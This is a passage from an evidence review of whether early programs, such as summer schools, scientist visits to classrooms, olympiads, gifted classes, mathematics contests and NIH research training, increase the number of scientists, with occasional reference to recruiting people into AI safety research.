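This mechanism depends on students who could succeed at an elite college but would not otherwise attend one. Fewer than half of the control group entered an elite college, despite near-perfect grades. Teenagers whose parents and teachers already expect them to apply to leading universities have much less to gain from a program that encourages it. A summer school that recruits from mathematics competitions or famous high schools will attract many such teenagers, so it may not raise their STEM degree rate by 12 points.

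In the trial, students who did not receive subsidized school lunches, a rough sign of higher family income, gained more than those who did, especially in elite and STEM degrees. Better-off families may find it easier to act on advice about colleges because they worry less about the cost. But most of the better-off students in the trial were still from groups underrepresented in science, and many would not otherwise have entered an elite college. The subgroup results give no estimate of the effect on students who were certain to attend one.

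The program may also have displaced other applicants. The six-week program had about 80 offers a year, so a rise of 16.7 points means roughly 13 more students a year entering the host university. If the university did not enlarge its first-year class, 13 other applicants went elsewhere. Many of them were presumably keen on engineering too, and many would have studied it at another good university. The country gains engineers only to the extent that the program's students benefited more from those places than the other 13 would have.

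In the Ford School of Public Policy's *'From STEM to earn'* (2026), Cohodes says that getting underrepresented students into high-quality colleges is "not a zero-sum game," and suggests that governments could also help less prestigious colleges support their science students. That support would increase the number of good places, which a summer program does not do. The programs' stated purpose was diversity, and for that purpose it matters a great deal who gets a place. An estimate of whether they enlarge a field also needs to count the displaced applicants.

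### An earlier estimate without a lottery

Before the trial, Robles had studied past applicants to the six-week program. Her conference abstract, *Influencing College Matriculation and Application Behavior* (Robles, 2015), identifies it as MITES, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She attended a similar program in high school and told J-PAL that it changed the course of her career.

Robles (2016), in *Three Essays on Access to Higher Education*, estimated that admission to the program increased enrolment at the host university by 30 percentage points among students who applied between 2005 and 2011. Admission also increased the share who majored in STEM, but had no detectable effect on graduation. Robles used unusually good records for this kind of work to compare admitted students with applicants who had reached the second-to-last stage of selection, and adjusted for the information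 that the selection staff had used.

The later trial found effects in the same direction, but its enrolment effect was 15 to 17 points, about half as large. Selection bias is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. University admissions staff helped choose the program's participants, so students who impressed them in spring may have impressed them again when applying to the university, for reasons that were never recorded.

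Still, the gap does not prove that the earlier method failed, because the two studies covered different years and somewhat different applicants, who may have responded differently. Robles (2018) describes the effect as a tripling of enrolment, which, with a gain of 30 points, implies that about 15% of similar applicants would have enrolled anyway. In the trial, only 6% of the control group enrolled, and the six-week program nearly quadrupled that share. A funder who relied on the earlier study would have been right that the program changed where students went to college, but could easily have expected twice as many extra enrolments as the trial found.

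### One-hour visits in French schools

The French trial by Breda and colleagues tested a classroom visit from a woman scientist, which is much cheaper than a summer program. In the 2015–16 school year, principals at 98 high schools in the Paris region picked classes suitable for a visit. The researchers randomly assigned these classes within each school, giving visits to 302 and leaving 299 as controls. The classes contained 19,451 students, about 13,700 of them in grade 10 and the others in the science track of grade 12, the final year. The researchers then used official records to see what the students enrolled in the following autumn.

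The visits had their clearest effect on grade 12 girls. The share who entered selective STEM programs rose from 11.0% to 14.1%. The share who entered mathematics, physics, computer science or engineering, where men are the majority, rose from 16.6% to 20.0%. The two categories overlap heavily. The visits changed the choice of about one girl in every two classes.

Most of this effect came from girls who were good at mathematics. That makes sense, because selective programs can reject applicants with weak grades, and meeting an inspiring visitor does not change a student's grades. The estimated effects on boys were small and not statistically significant, but the trial could not rule out that boys and girls responded equally.

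There is weaker evidence that the visits increased the total number of girls studying science. Girls' enrolment in STEM rose from 28.9% to 30.9%, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase of about −1 to +5 points. Their enrolment in earth and life sciences fell by 1.5 points, which could also be due to chance. Probably some girls moved into science from other subjects, while others switched from one science to another. A switch from biology to computer science doesn't make science as a whole larger, but for a field that needs mathematicians and programmers, it may be just as useful as a move from outside science.

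About 36% of grade 10 girls in the control group entered a science track the next year, and the estimated effect of a visit was −0.2 percentage points. Grade 10 had more than twice as many students as grade 12, so this estimate is fairly precise, and a gain of more than about 2 percentage points is unlikely.

The visits came before a real decision, since grade 10 students were choosing their track at the end of that year. But Breda and colleagues suggest that few of them were undecided enough for an hour with a scientist to change their choice. Strong students in France usually take the general science track by default because it keeps almost every university course open, so choosing it is weak evidence that a student wants to be a scientist. Most girls who turned it down were far from considering science. In the control group, only 24% of them could imagine working in a science-related job,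 compared with 87% of the girls who chose a science track.

The effect also varied with the visitor's job. Of the 56 women who took part, 35 worked in research and innovation at L'Oréal and 21 were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Visits by the L'Oréal employees raised girls' enrolment in selective STEM programs significantly more than visits by the others. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the women chose their schools from a list, first come first served, although the students the two groups met had similar recorded characteristics. The employees were older on average, more often had children and probably earned more, which may have made a scientific career look more attractive than a 30-year-old on a temporary research contract could.

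The visits also made students 4 to 10 points more likely to agree that women do not really like science. The visitors had told them that few women work in the field, and some students apparently concluded that women don't like it. The most effective visitors gave a good impression of scientific careers without dwelling on how few women have them. A talk about a small, neglected research field could backfire in the same way if students assume that so few people work in it for a good reason.

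The L'Oréal Foundation helped pay for the study, and the finding about the sponsor's employees is convenient for the sponsor. The main results deserve more trust because the researchers registered the trial and took enrolment data from government records.

### English summer schools

Two randomized trials in England tested summer schools that aim to get more disadvantaged and underrepresented students into higher education. The Centre for Transforming Access and Student Outcomes in Higher Education (TASO), which tests such programs, describes both trials in *Summer school evaluation*. The first covered online summer schools in 2021, and the second covered both in-person and online ones in 2022. Several universities and colleges took part. Some of the summer schools were for students under 16, and others were for older students.

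TASO ran the trials because the existing evidence was poor. A review it commissioned from the Education Policy Institute found that students who attended summer schools tended to have more confidence and better attitudes towards higher education, but the results for applications and entry were mixed. Most of the studies had no comparison group.

If, say, 94% of a summer school's participants would have applied to university anyway, even a perfect program could raise the application rate by at most 6 percentage points. People who volunteer to spend part of their summer at a university seldom need persuading to consider university, so an organiser who wants to reach undecided students has to look elsewhere.

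A program can still help when most students already intend to do what it encourages. In the American trial, 93% of students planned to major in STEM, yet barely half of the control group earned a STEM degree. The English summer schools could similarly help more students get the grades they need, apply and enrol. Enrolment records are the proper test of that. TASO scheduled its final report on the first trial for spring or summer 2025 and on the second for 2026, depending on when enrolment data became available. Even those reports can provide only a little evidence about what makes someone choose science, because the trials mainly measure whether people enter higher education.

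### Extra courses and general enrichment

Schools can also try to produce scientists by teaching all students more science. In the United States, Darolia and co-authors found that exposure to more STEM courses in high school did not increase the number of students who earned STEM degrees. Cohodes and colleagues compare this result with two more encouraging European studies. De Philippis found that exposure to more science at school made boys in the United Kingdom more likely to major in STEM, while Joensen and Nielsen found an increase in Denmark for girls only. Pallavi Banerjee's research on STEM enrichment in English schools also produced a null result.

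These results show no clear general rule. Extra teaching worked only on boys in one country, only on girls in another and on nobody in a third, which would be odd if it reliably created an interest in science. The courses, the school systems and the students who had been missing out beforehand all differed. An advanced course can matter a lot where universities require it for entry, but very little where students can catch up later.

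An average across a whole school can also hide an effect on a few people. Suppose one student in ten is seriously undecided about science, and an extra course persuades one in ten of those. The share who study science rises by one percentage point. That would be a respectable result for a cheap course, but few studies could detect it. A null result for all students is therefore good evidence against a large average effect, but much weaker evidence against an effect on the few people a small research field might need.

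The American summer programs give another reason to doubt that scientific content matters most. Their participants did only slightly better than the control group on a calculus question that autumn, and the difference was not significant. The programs also had little effect on plans to take advanced science and mathematics courses, which about three quarters of the control group already had. If the teaching had been the main cause of the extra degrees, it would probably have had a clearer effect on these results, although one calculus question is a crude test of six weeks' teaching.

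### What the successful programs had in common

The summer programs and the grade 12 visits both reached students shortly before they applied to university. Timing cannot be the full explanation, because the grade 10 visits also came before an important choice. The difference seems to be that the choice at university application separated students who would study science from those who would not, and enough students were close to undecided. Cohodes and colleagues similarly suggest that broad programs may have little effect if they do not change college applications.

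In both trials, the students who responded were already capable of doing what the program encouraged. The summer programs chose students with excellent grades and a stated interest in science. The French visits went to whole classes, but mainly affected girls who were strong in mathematics. A short program can help an able student who is already interested to aim higher or avoid dropping out, but neither trial suggests that it can turn an indifferent student into a scientist.

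Programs may not need to be long to have an effect. The French visits lasted only an hour, and the one-week program produced as many extra STEM degrees as the six-week one. The one-week program cost about $2,000 per student instead of $15,000, although it relied on staff and facilities that the longer program had already paid for. The university has since closed it. Meeting in person may matter more than length, since the residential programs increased STEM degrees more than the online one did. But that difference falls just short of statistical significance, and the online program also included five days on campus.

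These patterns come from a small number of studies, and someone could probably find other patterns in them. Both successful programs also worked with groups that are underrepresented in science, and may have succeeded by removing obstacles that other students do not face, such as not knowing how to apply or never having met a woman engineer. If so, a program for students without those obstacles might do less, even with the same timing.

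### From a degree to a research career

A science degree does not necessarily lead to a research career. Engineering accounts for most of the extra degrees in the American trial, and most engineers do not become researchers. The programs may also have made other careers more attractive. Cohodes and colleagues estimate that the programs raised students' potential earnings by 3 to 15%, based on what earlier graduates of the same colleges and subjects earned. A well-paid engineering job is a good outcome for the student, but it does not add anyone to a research field.

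Suppose that a residential program makes 100 offers and produces 12 more STEM graduates, and that one in twenty of those graduates goes into research (an invented rate). The program would then add 0.6 researchers across all of science and engineering, before allowing for displacement. A particular field, such as AI safety, would get only a small fraction of that unless the program also steered students towards it. The rate may be higher among graduates of elite universities, or for a program that selects for research ability. The trial did not measure this rate, because it ended with college records from 2023. Its oldest participants are now about 29, when many future researchers are only just finishing a doctorate.

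The French study stops even earlier, at enrolment in the first year of university. Some of the additional girls will have changed subject or left since then. Research on children who grow up around inventors follows people into their careers, but it measures the effect of place and family, not of a program that a funder could pay for.

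## Does early exposure create scientists, or do programs find people who were already on the way?

The Science Talent Search is an American competition for high-school students who do their own research. The economist Ian Calaway, who wrote *Early Mentors for Exceptional Students*, is studying 24,300 of its top students from 1943 to 2024, including 13 Nobel Prize winners. Doing research at 17, and winning recognition for it, may have started these people on scientific careers. But a teenager who completes a good research project is probably already on the way to such a career, in which case the competition identified future scientists rather than creating them. The list of winners can't show which explanation is right, because it would look the same under both.

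To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to compare people of similar ability who had different amounts of early contact with science. Those with more contact should do better in science if contact creates scientists, but only about as well as the others if programs mostly find people who were already on the way.

### Children who grew up around inventors

In *Who becomes an inventor in America* (2017), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patent records for 1.2 million inventors to American tax records to study the families and places that inventors came from. About 8 in 1,000 children from the richest 1% of families became inventors, ten times the rate among children from the poorer half of families.

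Bell and colleagues used test scores from New York City schools to check whether differences in ability explained some of this gap. Third-grade mathematics scores predicted who would later hold a patent, but accounted for less than a third of the gap between rich and poor. Eighth-grade scores accounted for about half, because poorer children had fallen further behind by then. Even among children with similar early scores, those from rich families were much more likely to become inventors.

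But a test at age eight misses a lot, including curiosity, so Bell and colleagues also studied children whose families had moved. Children who moved at a young age to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors. Families do not move at random, and a family that moves to Silicon Valley may already care about technology. Comparing children who arrived at different ages helps, because their parents chose the same kind of place but those who arrived younger spent more of their childhood there.

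The most persuasive evidence for early exposure is what inventors' children went on to invent. Bell and colleagues found that they were most likely to patent in exactly their father's technology class, and less likely in classes further from his. The analysis used more than 450 classes, including amplifiers and antennas, according to the patent law blog Written Description (2017). Intelligence or good schooling would help a child invent anything, but neither explains why an amplifier designer's son would choose amplifiers over antennas.

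A father can still pass on a specific aptitude, or help his son get a job at his company. Neighbours are a better test because they do not share the child's genes, and the same pattern held for them. Children from Minneapolis were more likely to invent medical devices even if they lived somewhere else as adults, so local jobs cannot be the whole explanation. Girls were more likely to invent in a given technology class if they had grown up near women who invented in it, but living near men who did made no difference. Parents' choice of neighbourhood is unlikely to explain this, because parents who like computers may choose to live near others who do, but they are unlikely to choose an area by the sex of its inventors.

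Written Description points out that much of the case rests on these technology classes. Invention is also so rare that a large relative effect adds few inventors. Even if exposure could close the entire gap in invention rates between children from the richest 1% of families and those from the poorer half, more than 100 children would need exposure to produce one additional inventor.

Bell and colleagues found that women and people from poor families were as scarce among high-impact inventors as among inventors in general. If the most gifted children became inventors whatever their childhood was like, and more exposure added only mediocre ones, both groups would be less scarce among high-impact inventors. They concluded that there are many "lost Einsteins", children who would have made important inventions if they had grown up around innovation.

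### Following talented children for decades

Evidence that early ability predicts scientific careers comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Children of about 12 or 13 who had done well on ordinary school tests took the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for students several years older. The SAT could distinguish extraordinary students from good ones even when both got every question right on school tests. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that the study grew to five cohorts with more than 5,000 participants.

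*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) covers 1,650 people who were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13. About forty years later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, and together the group had published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents. Vanderbilt University's *Who Rises* (2014) describes a later cohort that joined in the early 1980s, whose scores put them in about the top 1 in 10,000 children. By age 38, 44% of them had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of American adults.

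A two-hour test at 13 therefore predicts a good deal about a career, but about 96% of the larger group did not become tenured professors at major research universities. Some did not want to, and many did other valuable work. Most children with this much mathematical talent could have pursued several different careers.

The study cannot show what enrichment added, because its researchers also developed advanced courses and other help for gifted children. They had no randomly chosen group of equally high scorers who went without such help. The closest substitute is a comparison of children who skipped a grade with similarly able children who did not. According to Nature (2016), the children who skipped were 60% more likely to earn a doctorate or a patent, and more than twice as likely to earn a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Skipping may explain part of the difference,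 but children who skip a grade may also be more ambitious or have more determined parents.

The study is poorly suited to show that early cognitive ability affects achievement more than practice or family background does, although Nature also took it as evidence of this. A score at 13 already reflects thirteen years of upbringing, and talent searches can miss gifted children in poor and rural districts, a criticism Nature reports. A sample that leaves out many of the children with the fewest opportunities will tend to understate how much opportunity matters.

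### Equal olympiad scores, different countries

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high-school students, allows a fairer comparison because contestants from rich and poor countries face the same six problems. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. About 22% earned a doctorate in mathematics, and each additional point scored, out of a possible 42, was associated with a 1 percentage point increase in that share. Gold medallists who earned a mathematics doctorate were about fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as other graduates of the ten leading doctoral programs.

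The pattern is similar in other subjects. In *Finding Young Einsteins* (2025), Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang report that medallists at the international science olympiads, who number about 1,000 a year, go on to win 10% of the world's most prestigious science prizes. Olympiad medals therefore predict later success impressively well, but the olympiads did not necessarily cause any of it.

Agarwal and Gaule tested whether the medals themselves matter, using regression discontinuity at the medal cutoffs. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 a silver. They estimated that a better medal raised the share who earned a mathematics doctorate by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −4 to +6). A better medal probably doesn't turn many people into mathematicians. This test cannot measure the effect of the years of training beforehand, because contestants on both sides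 of the cutoff had that training.

About 26% of the contestants from high-income countries earned a mathematics doctorate. The rate was 15 percentage points lower for contestants from low-income countries who competed in the same year and got the same score. Agarwal and Gaule also report that these contestants produced 34% fewer mathematics publications and received 56% fewer citations, but they treat differences in logarithms as percentages. Exact conversion gives about 29% and 43%. Both sets of figures are rough, since most contestants presumably never published any mathematics.

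Country should have made no difference if an olympiad score fully captured how far a teenager had already come and nothing afterwards mattered. The gap may instead arise because students in poorer countries treat the contest as a route into university and care less about mathematics itself, or because they train harder for it, so that the same score reflects less underlying ability. Agarwal and Gaule doubt the second explanation because training camps and materials are presumably better in rich countries. Weak local universities and the need to earn money soon after graduation are also plausible causes, but the data cannot show how much each contributed.

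Agarwal and Gaule searched online for the medallists' current jobs and found no sign that those from low-income countries were more likely to work in other academic subjects or in visible industry jobs. Some may have had useful careers but no online profile.

### What gifted classes add

Regression discontinuity studies of gifted classes come closer to showing what enrichment adds, though they usually measure school results instead of careers.

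Bui, Craig and Imberman (2014), in *Is Gifted Education a Bright Idea?*, compared students just above and just below the entry requirements for gifted programs in a large American school district. Those who qualified had much stronger classmates but did no better on achievement tests. The economists also studied lotteries for places at gifted magnet schools, which draw students from across the district. Winners had better teachers, and classmates about one standard deviation ahead, but improved only in science. Their course grades and class rank fell, and the economists suspect that feeling mediocre among better students offset some of the benefits.

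In *Does Gifted Education Work? For Which Students?* (2014), Card and Giuliano found that separate fourth-grade gifted classes in another large district had no measurable effect on some children and a large effect on others. Most children needed an IQ of 130 to qualify, while poorer children and those still learning English needed 116. Children just above either threshold did no better in reading or mathematics than those just below. The schools filled the remaining seats with children who had missed the IQ threshold but had the highest test scores in their year. These children gained in both subjects, especially if they were Black, Hispanic or from low-income families. In a 2016 study of the same kind of class, Card and Giuliano put the gain for Black and Hispanic children at half a standard deviation, which is very large for a change of classroom. The gain lasted until at least sixth grade.

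The difference is probably due to what the children would have had otherwise. A child with a high IQ and attentive parents may do well in any classroom, whereas a gifted class may give a hard-working child whom teachers had overlooked demanding work for the first time. Gifted classes may also suit high achievers better than children with high IQs. Test scores don't show how many of the children became scientists.

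### Teachers who run mathematics contests

A contest can identify talented students, and it can also make students better. Calaway (2024) tried to separate these two effects in *Early Mentors for Exceptional Students*. He studied American schools where a teacher began running Math League, a cheap contest for keen students, and counted how many students at each school reached roughly the top 3,200 in a different national competition. After a teacher started the contest, that number rose by 248% at middle schools and 110% at high schools.

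Much of the increase seems to have come from schools entering the national competition for the first time. Calaway could not observe which schools entered, so he used a statistical model to distinguish schools that entered but had no top scorers from schools that never entered. He estimates that at schools already taking part, a teacher increased the number of top scorers by 52% at high schools and 18% at middle schools, though the middle school figure could easily be due to chance. Teachers apparently both found talent and improved it, but the estimated share of each depends on the model. The effects were larger at schools with more poor students, possibly because richer schools were more likely to offer the competition already.

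Calaway then looked at 8,719 students who had been top scorers in middle school. Those with a high-school mentor were 2.2 percentage points more likely to earn a PhD than similar students without one, but they may also have been keener, so Calaway compared students by whether a nearby high school in the same district offered Math League. This method estimates an effect of 22.5 points, which is hard to believe when only 8% of the students earned a PhD. The 95% confidence interval, about −3 to +48, includes zero.

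This estimate may be too high because of how Calaway identified mentored students. He could not see who took part in Math League, so he counted students as having a mentor only if they got a perfect score in at least one contest. Having a program nearby raised the share of such students by 9 percentage points. The 22.5-point estimate comes from dividing the effect of a nearby program on the share of students with PhDs by that 9-point increase, which implies that a nearby program raised the PhD share by about 2 points. If teachers also helped students who never got a perfect score, this calculation attributes the benefits of a larger group to a smaller one. The 2-point effect would still be worthwhile, though it is just as uncertain.

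Few of the teachers were prodigies themselves. Only 4% of those Calaway found on LinkedIn listed a selective university, and in Wisconsin most were ordinary mathematics teachers in mid-career. Calaway estimates that about 11,000 more top scorers would have been identified between 1994 and 2020 if some 8,000 high schools without such a teacher had had one, or roughly one more student a year for every 20 schools. The estimate assumes that all those schools could have found someone as committed as the teachers who volunteered, which Calaway considers unlikely.

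### Looking for talent in poorer countries

About 90% of young people live in developing economies, according to F&D's *The Economics of Talent* (2025), but people born in the United States, Europe and Japan have won most of the Nobel Prizes in science. Two recent randomized trials tested whether online mathematics courses could help talented students in other countries.

Agarwal and Gaule (2026), in *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, recruited 620 students from 44 countries through national olympiad organisations. Half got an 18-week online course in advanced combinatorics, the mathematics of counting, with live classes and marked homework. The others got the same textbook and a study plan. Being offered the course raised final exam scores by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. Around 40% of the students skipped the exam, and Agarwal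 and Gaule gave them a score of zero. The gain remained under most other assumptions about their scores.

About half of the students with a place in the program barely used it, and 15% stayed fully engaged to the end. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that a fully engaged student gained 0.66 standard deviations. Students' background and earlier results explained less than 10% of the variation in engagement, so a program could not have reliably picked in advance the students who would persist.

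The researchers had expected the course to help most where training was poor, but the estimated gain was 0.27 standard deviations in capital cities and 0.05 elsewhere. It was also larger in countries with better olympiad records. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the course widened the gap, but there is also no evidence that the course narrowed it. Most of the students were not very deprived. Three quarters had a parent with a university degree, and 95% had internet access at home. Because the control group had a textbook, the trial compared teaching with self-study rather than with no access to the material.

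Students in the other trial had far fewer advantages. In *Identifying and Nurturing Math Talent*, Adajar, Duflo and colleagues (2025) worked with government schools in Tamil Nadu, India, mostly in rural areas, where the typical father was a daily-wage worker. They started with the exam results of 112,630 seventh graders, gave 9,709 of them a sample chapter of a demanding American course, and chose 2,490 for the trial. They then randomly chose two thirds of the schools to receive tablets and the full online course for their selected students. About 20% of the invited students completed the course successfully, although even students near the top of the state's government schools typically know only about as much math as an average American of the same age.

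The trial also compared ways of choosing students. Of the students chosen for their work on the sample chapter, 28% completed the course, compared with 12% of those chosen by school exam scores. A program looking for unusual talent may learn more by having people try the work than by asking for their grades. Tutoring seemed to do harm. About 29% of the students without a tutor finished, compared with 11% of those with group tutoring, and the researchers cannot yet explain why.

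Evidence that the course made students better at mathematics in general is weaker. On a separate problem-solving exam, students who had the course solved 5% more problems than the control group, which could be due to chance. Leaving out students who cheated raises the gain to 9% and makes it statistically significant, but the cheating happened after the lottery, so excluding them could reintroduce selection bias. The exam was also much too hard, with an average score of 11%. The researchers have since begun offering 600 students several more years of courses, which should be a better test of whether any of them reach a university science program.

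### Where a program can change the most

Programs that admit only students with proven talent can increase the number of scientists by helping a small number of people. If better opportunities could close the whole gap in mathematics doctorates between olympiad contestants from low-income and high-income countries, there would be one additional doctorate for about every seven contestants given those opportunities. Adding one inventor would require reaching more than 100 children. But only about 26 contestants a year came from low-income countries, so closing the gap would have added roughly four doctorates a year worldwide. To add many more, a program would have to find able students before they reach an olympiad, when they are harder to identify.

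Overall, the evidence suggests that an extra program makes the most difference to able people who have little access to anything similar. The gifted classes and mathematics contests both seemed to help disadvantaged students more. The 44-country trial is weak evidence against this, as is the American summer-program trial, in which better-off students gained more. These results may differ because students often face several obstacles at once. A free course is of limited use to someone who cannot afford university afterwards. In a survey described in the Center for Global Development's *The BIG Idea*, 90% of olympiad contestants from developing countries wanted to study abroad as undergraduates, but fewer than half did. The people who wrote the post run a scholarship program for such students, so they have an interest in the problem, but the gap is large. A scholarship might change more for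 these students than another course would.

Access also depends on the field. An olympiad medallist at a famous London school already has plenty of opportunities to become a mathematician, so another mathematics camp, even one with links to AI safety, may do little to make her a researcher. But she may never have met anyone working in a small or new field. The technology-class results suggest that childhood contact can affect which subject an inventor chooses, so a program might bring her into such a field even if she would have become a researcher anyway.

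## Does research training early in a career turn people into researchers?

During the Vietnam War, thousands of newly qualified American doctors applied to spend two or three years learning to do research, many of them mainly to stay out of the war. Most research programs attract people who already want to do research, but the draft brought in doctors who might never have considered it. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019; revised version published in *Research Policy*, 2021) followed 3,075 of the applicants through almost their entire careers.

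### Doctors who came to avoid the draft

The Associate Training Program began in 1953 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, with about 15 medical graduates. The trainees, called associates, usually arrived after medical school and some hospital training. They worked under NIH scientists in Bethesda, Maryland, then one of the best places in the world for medical research, and could take evening courses in basic science. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen, who worked there in the program's early years, thought it important that associates choose their own problems rather than be servants on a senior scientist's project.

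Associates became officers of the US Public Health Service, so their time at NIH counted as military service. In the late 1960s the armed forces drafted about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year, while the Public Health Service had room for only about 700 doctors, dentists and other health workers. Roughly 20% of eligible male graduates applied to the program in 1963. By 1971 the figure may have been close to 80%, though the evidence is anecdotal. Anthony Fauci, later the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, recalled going to NIH "because I didn't have any choice." NIH could not fill its places after the draft ended.

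The draft changed who applied, but it did not make admission random. Azoulay and colleagues also could not use the draft lottery as a natural experiment, because it did not cover doctors, who had already deferred their service as students. They had to compare people who attended with people who did not.

This was possible because an NIH archivist came across boxes of index cards at the National Archives in 2015. Historians had believed that the records of unsuccessful applicants no longer existed. The cards cover men who passed a first screening on paper and came to NIH for interviews between 1965 and 1975. Of these, 1,929 attended the program and 1,146 did not. No record survives of who received offers, so some of the 1,146 may have turned one down. Azoulay and colleagues traced the men's careers up to 2017 and lost track of only 13.

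Only one of those who missed out appears to have served in the Vietnam theatre, and many trained in research at university hospitals. Associates spent on average only about half a year longer in training in total. The comparison is therefore between NIH training and the ordinary training of a promising young doctor, which often included some research.

### Effects on careers and output

Azoulay and colleagues used each man's medical school, hospital, publications, honours and other records to estimate his chance of attending. They then gave extra weight to associates with weak records and to non-attendees with strong ones, so that the two groups had similar records. The last column of this table gives the estimated effects after that adjustment.

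| Outcome | Did not attend | Attended | Estimated effect of attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 46% | 69% | +17 points |
| Last job was in research | 30% | 52% | +19 points |
| Joined the research elite | 2.2% | 7.7% | +2.5 points |
| Publications after training | 37 | 78 | +64% |
| Citations to those publications | 1,988 | 5,131 | +78% |
| Patents | 0.7 | 1.7 | +64% |
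| NIH grants, in 2015 dollars | $4.5 million | $12.4 million | +85% |

The "research elite" are people who won a Nobel Prize, joined one of the national academies, or received one of two prestigious kinds of research support. Seven associates won Nobel Prizes, and none of the other applicants did.

The paper's abstract describes participants as "twice as likely" to choose a research job, but that refers to odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so they rise faster than the probability. Adding 17 points to the 46% of non-attendees who started in research gives 63%, about 1.4 times as many. That is still a very large effect for a training program. If it is right, every six places produced about one additional person who started a research career, before allowing for displacement.

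Some of the gain in output comes from more doctors going into research, because the publication counts include doctors who left research and published nothing. But the program also seems to have made researchers more productive. Among the 2,584 men who published at least once after training, attending raised the number of publications by an estimated 48%.

The program also changed what the associates worked on. Those who kept publishing produced more than twice as many basic science articles as they otherwise would have, and about 54% more articles connecting laboratory work to a disease. Other clinical articles increased by only about 12%, which could be due to chance. NIH prided itself on having laboratories beside hospital wards, and the associates' later work reflected that.

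### The remaining selection problem

The scientists who interviewed applicants were trying to choose future researchers. The applicants who attended had published more beforehand (1.0 papers on average, compared with 0.6), were more likely to belong to a medical honour society (38% against 26%), and had applied to more of NIH's institutes. Weighting removes these differences, but it cannot adjust for differences that emerged only in the interview.

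Azoulay and colleagues argue that interviewers could learn little about applicants' potential. Most applicants had no publications, and people who helped choose associates remembered the choice as extremely difficult. Harold Varmus, a future Nobel laureate, thought he got his place because he had studied literature and the interviewer's wife, a poet, complained that her husband's colleagues never talked about books. Other research also suggests that interviews predict performance poorly. In 1979 a medical school in Houston had to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews, and they did about as well as their classmates.

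The statistical checks support the same conclusion. The effect on publications was about as large, or larger, among applicants who had not published anything. Unrecorded differences would have to matter at least 1.5 times as much as all the recorded ones to explain away the effects on output.

I find this fairly convincing about talent and less convincing about interest. Interviewers who could not recognise a future Nobel laureate could still ask applicants whether they wanted to go into private practice. Applicants who wanted to do research would also have been more likely to accept an offer. The changes in research style do not rule out a difference in prior interest, because young doctors who already preferred the laboratory to the clinic might have sought out NIH for that reason. Adjusting for the recorded differences reduced the gap in first jobs from 23 points to 17. If unrecorded interest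 in research accounted for another 6 points, the true effect would be about 11 points, still a large one.

Fauci said that without the program, "I would probably be practicing medicine right now on 69th Street." He may be right, but nearly half of the applicants who did not attend also began their careers in research.

The best comparison comes from 1970 to 1972, when the draft put the most pressure on doctors to apply and the two groups were of similar size. Attending raised the share who started in research by 17 percentage points in those years too. Among men who applied between 1973 and 1975, the increase was slightly smaller, at about 14 points, but the gain in publications fell to 15% and could be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues think the program's effect on publications most likely shrank because good research training had become available elsewhere.

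### Two years at NIH and ten weeks elsewhere

We should not expect similar effects from the ten-week fellowships now common in AI safety. An NIH associate spent at least ten times as long in research, enough time to fail at one project, start another and publish the results. Most applicants also owed the government two years of service whatever they did, so they gave up little by trying research. A fellow who takes a summer away from another career gives up more, and has usually already decided that the field is interesting, so the program has fewer people to persuade.

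Associates also entered a growing profession after the program. American medical schools more than doubled their faculties between 1975 and 2005, and former associates filled many of the senior posts. Where posts are scarce, the same training could change who becomes a researcher without adding many researchers.

Associates who stayed for three years or more did better than those who stayed for two. Compared with not attending, the longer stay had an estimated gain of 26 points in research jobs and 106% in publications, while the shorter stay had gains of 17 points and 49%. The extra training may not explain all of this difference, because NIH scientists had watched the associates work for two years by then, and the people who stayed on were probably the ones who were enjoying it and doing well.

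### Fellowships and grants for people already in research

NIH also funds postdoctoral fellowships, which pay for training after a doctorate. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all applications from 1980 to 2000 and compared applicants on either side of the funding cutoff. A fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%.

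That is a much smaller gain than Azoulay and colleagues found, but the studies are hard to compare because one covers five years and the other a whole career. The applicants differed too. A postdoctoral applicant has already spent years training for research, and someone who is turned down for a fellowship can often work in the same laboratory on another grant. In an earlier working paper, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren found that a standard NIH research grant also led to about one extra publication, which was an increase of only 7% for these more established scientists. They suggest that many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere, in which case the study doesn't show how much scientists would publish without any grant.

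A study of Dutch scientists found larger effects on careers but no effect on output. The Netherlands gives grants of about €250,000 to people who have recently finished a doctorate, in strict order of their evaluation scores. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers in each competition. Of the winners, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the losers. Ten to sixteen years after the first competition, 28% of the winners and 19% of the losers were full professors. The sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of cumulative advantage the "Matthew effect", after the biblical line that those who have will be given more.

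The early grant did not measurably increase publications or citations, so better research doesn't seem to explain the winners' later success. Part of the difference is that about 59% of the winners applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 40% of the losers. If winners had applied at their actual rate but succeeded only as often as the losers who applied, about 15% would have won a grant. The extra applications alone therefore explain about 5 of the 16 percentage points. The rest may come from reviewers being impressed by the first grant, or from winners having more time to write a good proposal.

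Another of Bol and colleagues' findings matters more for the size of a field. Losing applicants mostly stayed in academia and did not move abroad, but they stopped entering these competitions. The number of grants and professorships was limited, and the grant changed which scientists got ahead, but there is little sign that it changed how many scientists there were.

### Does failure make scientists better?

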